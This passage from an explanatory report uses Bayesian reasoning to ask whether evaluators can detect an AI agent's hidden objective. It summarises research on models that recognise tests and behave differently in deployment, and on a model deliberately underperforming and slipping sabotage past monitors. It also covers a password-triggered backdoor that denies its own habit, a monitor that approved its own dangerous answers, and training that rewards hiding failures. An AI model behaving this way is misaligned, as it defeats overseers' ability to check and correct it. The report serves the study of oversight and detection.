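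Instructions that make honest work more predictable depend less on this guess. With the original table, when an agent copying payroll data produced 20 unusual entries in 100, the manager was almost certain that it was tidying. If the list of folders lowers the rate of unusual entries during tidying to 0.02 and the payroll agent behaves as before, the same 20 entries make her almost certain of H. She would be right to stop the agent, even though it was after different files than she thought.

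## Language models whose objective is uncertain

The agent in the archive could be a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to follow instructions and give it tools to open files or run commands. They don't write its objective into the program, so they have to infer what objective the training produced.

| Part of the model | In the archive | For a language model |
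|---|---|---|
| Observer | The manager | An evaluator who tests the model |
| Hidden state | Task A or H | The model's objective, and whether the situation looks like a test to it |
| Observations | Log entries | Answers, tool calls, written reasoning, activations |
| Emission probabilities | 0.1 and 0.4 for an unusual entry | Estimates from models whose objective the evaluator knows, if she has any |

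Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model produces before it answers or acts. Activations are the numbers that its network computes as it runs. An evaluator can read both and can restart the model from the same point thousands of times.

The correspondence is also loose because a language model may have no single objective. It may refuse a request in one wording and carry it out in another, with no goal that explains both, and its behaviour may drift over a long conversation. As in the archive, "the objective is H" describes only a pattern of behaviour. Output independence also fails because each word depends on the words before it, so it is often safer to count a whole conversation as one observation. Most of the research below deals with the same kind of inference but does not use hidden Markov models.

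### A theorem about models that recognise a test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks when a model's behaviour under test can identify its objective. A test covers a limited set of situations, and the model may receive a signal that correlates with testing, such as a standard phrase in its instructions. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal, even if nothing in the model represents the idea of a test.

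The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
- The possible objectives include some that make behaviour depend on the signal.
- Two of the possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and to different behaviour somewhere else.

It concludes that no test covering those situations can distinguish the two objectives from behaviour alone. In the proof, the probability of any test record is an average over the values of the signal. The quantity averaged is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's responses, given that value. Both objectives give the same response probabilities for every signal that occurs during testing, so every record is equally probable under both, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however often the evaluator repeats the test.

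The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, which states that the two objectives agree in every case the evaluator checks. The proof doesn't strictly require the model to recognize tests, because a model that misbehaves only on one untested question would also pass. But recognition makes the assumption more plausible. Without it, the evaluator could look for disagreements by testing the model on the same requests that users send. A model that recognizes tests can treat the same request differently in a test and in real use, so adding more requests won't help unless the evaluator also removes the signal that distinguishes the two.

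Nor does the theorem establish that any actual model meets the assumptions, or how probable that is. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit and adds a bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use:

total variation distance ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the signal and the situation. It measures how much the signal reveals about whether the situation is a test. If the signal reveals nothing, the model must behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

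In a simulation, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava tiles. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent, which means the second failed nearly every time the guardrails were missing.

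Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label REFUSE when its instructions marked a request as a test and COMPLY when they marked it as real use. The model gave the correct label every time on requests it had not seen before. This proves that such a model can exist, but this one was trained on examples already marked as tests or real use.

The model's behaviour also depended on the exact wording of the announcement. Given 2,880 reworded announcements, it produced a valid label for only a third, and all but one of those labels were REFUSE. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed something odd, because the model kept breaking its usual format. But she would have seen COMPLY only once, so she would have learned little about how the model behaves in use.

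### When the model recognises only some tests

The theorem covers perfect imitation. For a partial case, suppose that a model with task H behaves as under A with probability b at each entry, because something in the situation looks like a test. Otherwise it behaves as H normally would. The probability of observation o is then

P_b(o) = b × P(o | A) + (1 − b) × P(o | H)

The chi-squared distance is a convenient measure of how far this is from honest behaviour. It squares the difference between the two probabilities of each observation, divides by the probability under A, and adds up the results. Since P_b(o) − P(o | A) = (1 − b) × (P(o | H) − P(o | A)), imitation multiplies the whole distance by (1 − b)². In the archive, the distance without imitation is

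(0.4 − 0.1)² / 0.1 + (0.6 − 0.9)² / 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

so with imitation it is exactly (1 − b)². When two distributions are close, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about half the chi-squared distance, so the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − b)². The last column gives the time to move from a belief of 0.05 to 0.95 for an evaluator who knows b.

| b | Rate of unusual entries | Chi-squared distance | Nats per entry | Entries needed |
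|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.311 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.092 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.017 | 340 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.0046 | 1,280 |

Raising b from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the wait about four times as long. The careful agent's rate of 0.15 corresponds to b = 5/6, so an agent that sometimes recognises a test can look just like one that is always slightly cautious.

This assumes that the model recognises the test separately at each entry, whereas a phrase in its standing instructions would reveal the test from the start. If the model then has a 0.8 probability of behaving perfectly throughout, the evaluator has the same problem as the manager did with the agent that needed an opportunity, and even an endless clean log lowers her belief only from 0.05 to 0.040. More tests would help, as restarting that agent did, unless the same phrase appears in all of them.

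### Looking for sabotage in simulated research

The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to make its tests hard for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5) worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Each task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, for example by doing poor work on training data meant to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. Another language model played the users and made up the results of tool calls.

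Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a small share of the records, but people who read a sample of these judged them all to be false positives. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often openly refused safety-related tasks, and refusals provide less evidence about whether a model would sabotage the work if it accepted.

The researchers measured recognition in two ways. First, they counted how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These percentages are not values of b, because models often mentioned the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real, and a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't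 read its reasoning.

Second, they showed models pairs of records and asked which came from a test. When the simulation used ordinary tasks taken from the institute's own work, even the best model picked the right record only 62 percent of the time. If it can do no better, the signal carries about 0.03 nats of information, and Santos-Grueiro's bound limits the difference between its behaviour in testing and in use to 0.24. That limit is still large, because an action that never appears in the tests could have a probability of 0.24 in use.

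The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high. More realistic tools and users don't remove this clue. Souly and colleagues point out that the clue matters less if the model is given equally sensitive tasks in real use, because it would suspect a test there too.

### How little a clean result proves

Suppose that an assessment catches half of the models with a hidden objective and clears every model without one. If the prior is 0.05, then after a pass

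probability of H = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026

A pass therefore only halves the probability that concerns the evaluator. After a pass, that probability would be 0.005 if the assessment catches 90 percent of such models and 0.045 if it catches 10 percent.

The case study doesn't report what share of sabotage its tests would catch. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed examples of sabotage to tune their grader on, and they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught. An evaluator could estimate the share by running the same tests on models deliberately trained to have a hidden objective, although those might be easier to catch than a model that acquired one by accident.

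### Predicting misconduct from innocent beginnings

A supervisor usually wants to stop an agent before it does anything plainly wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether people and language models can predict misconduct from the steps that lead up to it. It contains 1,000 sequences of actions in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life, arranged in pairs that show an ethical and an unethical way of doing the same task. In one unethical sequence, someone running university admissions publishes criteria, changes their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. These steps are all normal, but here they prepare for choosing favoured candidates.

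GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences, each five to ten steps long, and the researchers edited out wording that revealed the hidden objective. The reader sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The table shows average F1 scores (F1 is the same as the F-measure used in the airport study).

| Reader | F1 score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
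| Linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175 to 0.261 |

With equal numbers of ethical and unethical sequences, a reader that flagged every sequence as unethical would score 0.667. Two small models scored exactly that, so they probably flagged nearly everything. The Qwen3Guard models, which specialise in recognising unsafe content, did far worse because these steps contain little that is openly unsafe. The human score may overstate how well people do, since it covers only a fifth of the sequences and the researchers excluded people who scored below 0.3.

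Scores rose as readers saw more of the steps, as expected if evidence accumulates. In the archive, each unusual entry counts against the agent on its own, but in *PreAct-Bench* a single step is barely more probable under the hidden objective, and the suspicion comes from how the steps fit together. A filter would therefore need hidden states for the stages of a plan, as in the plan libraries for computer intruders. When the Qwen3 models missed an unethical sequence, their written reasoning mostly showed them judging steps one at a time or trusting formal procedures.

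Reasoning at length lowered the largest Qwen3 model's score from 0.796 to 0.588, but it brought the model's probabilities closer to people's ratings. This matters to a supervisor who wants probabilities as well as a single answer.

In results calculated for a population in which 8 percent of sequences are unethical, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 percent of the unethical sequences. Gemma3-27B missed 14 percent, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. No model combined a miss rate of at most 25 percent with a precision of at least 70 percent. The sequences are all synthetic, so these rates may not apply to real agents, whose preparations could be longer and less tidy.

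Few systems for monitoring language models use formal methods like those the manager applied to her log. *PreAct-Bench* mentions one exception, Pro2Guard, which applies probabilistic model checking to an agent's partly completed actions.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can reveal its purpose before it acts, but only if the model writes that purpose down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

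Observing a model can also change the evidence it produces. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

Such a decline makes a clean record weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose that 60 percent of models with a hidden objective reveal it somewhere in their reasoning, and that no other models appear to. A clean record then lowers an observer's probability that a model has a hidden objective from 0.05 to 0.021. If the share falls to 20 percent, the same record lowers it only to 0.040. Because the clean record looks the same in both cases, the evaluator can't tell which share applies without testing models that she knows to be misbehaving.

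OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests it may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI stresses that most of the evasion happened when Astra was instructed to do it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That comparison alone is ambiguous, because flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor detected only half as much of it. However, according to the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, flags for minor misbehaviour were almost exactly as common for both models. If the monitor had missed more of Astra's misbehaviour in general, those flags would probably have fallen too, so this somewhat supports OpenAI's case.

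The post's conclusion is less favourable. In a staged test, Sol followed harmful instructions from other agents on a message board in 52 percent of cases and Astra in none, but in realistic work settings Astra was only two to three times better. The post argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without changing what caused them, and that little else could explain the pattern. But the same pattern would also appear if Astra recognised staged tests, or if it had improved most on the clearest cases.

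### Reading the activations

If a model's outputs contain no evidence of its objective, an evaluator can look at its activations. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a model which deceives strategically probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is concealing the truth. A linear probe, which raises a flag when a weighted sum of the activations is high enough, may detect this. The theorem on verifiability doesn't rule this method out, because it concerns only behaviour.

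To show why outputs may not be enough, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a question about physics, and to deny this habit unless someone gave a password. A monitor that questioned the model got convincing denials. An evaluator could still have found the habit in the outputs by comparing the model's physics answers with its other answers, but she would have had to think of physics first. An observer has the same problem when her list of possible hidden tasks is wrong.

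A language model can also be an unreliable monitor. Another of the FAR.AI team's models classified dangerous responses accurately in nearly all cases but approved its own answers about biological weapons, which it identified without labels. A linear probe has no preferences that could lead it to hide another system's misbehaviour.

The team proposes probing the agent's own activations but gives no accuracy figures, and it warns that a probe trained on one kind of deception may fail on another. The linear probe in *PreAct-Bench* read the activations of a model that was judging someone else's actions, so its results don't establish how well the proposed probes would work.

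Suppose a probe flags 50 percent of models with H and 2 percent of the others. One flag would raise the belief in H from 0.05 to 0.57, even if the model's behaviour was perfect. However, the evaluator can't apply the likelihood ratio of 25 again for every answer she checks, because a probe that responds to a harmless feature of the model will probably do so repeatedly.

Models could also learn to hide information from a probe. The FAR.AI team thinks ordinary training is less likely to cause this than to make outputs misleading, because a model's abilities depend on its internal representations and training puts less direct pressure on those than on outputs. The team recommends monitoring both outputs and internal representations, especially since probes take little compute to run.

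### Training by evaluators who see only part

Developers often train models on evaluators' judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more probable. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people comparing examples see only part of the behaviour.

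In one example, an agent can install software and the evaluator sees a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean that it skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator gives 0 points for skipping the installation, −2 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one, and believes that an empty log conceals a failure with probability 0.1. She then values an empty log at −0.5 on average, so training favours hiding a failure over showing it, even though she scores hidden failures lower. If she put the probability above 0.4, training would no longer favour hiding failures over showing them.

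Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the agent's behaviour fully determines what the evaluator sees. If training picks a way of behaving that looks best to her but isn't, it must do at least one of two things:

- It makes her overestimate the agent more than the best behaviour would, which they call deceptive inflation.
- It makes her underestimate the agent less, at a real cost, which they call overjustification. An agent might fill the log with details that she would rather not read, in order to prove that it did the work.

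The behaviour's apparent value equals its real value plus her overestimate minus her underestimate. So if the apparent value rises while the real value falls, her overestimate must have grown or her underestimate must have shrunk.

The agent in the example has no separate task such as gathering records. Training has selected its actions for their effect on the evaluator's belief, so its behavior can meet this report's definition of deception if it misleads her about which task it is pursuing. If the manager's list of tasks contains only A and H, the hidden Markov model has no state for "doing whatever looks good in the log".

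Knowing what the evaluator can see sometimes helps. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted version found it in three cases, once by luck. In the fourth, different outcomes produced the same log, so it was impossible to infer from the evaluator's feedback how she valued each outcome.

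In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of a few features she cares about. Evaluators in an earlier experiment approved of a robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was actually in front of it. A developer who knew what they believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping. In theory, feedback reveals what an evaluator values if her beliefs across different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Her beliefs are hard to determine, so Lang and Forré suggest using language models to approximate them.

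*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that reads the full record and reports any deception it finds. A separate verifier scores the report. A correct accusation gives the monitor c points and the agent a penalty. The monitor gets 0 points for correctly reporting no deception and loses c points for any wrong report.

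If the verifier is perfect and the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving, every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. If the verifier is imperfect, its average error must also stay below c/2. Otherwise, a false accusation against an honest agent could score as well as a correct report of no deception, because their true scores differ by only c and errors can shift both.

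In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the method raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3 percent on a search task and 39.8 percent on a shopping task, compared with the best alternatives. The guarantee covers only deception that leaves evidence in the record, so the monitor cannot detect a model that behaves well throughout training because the situation looks like a test.
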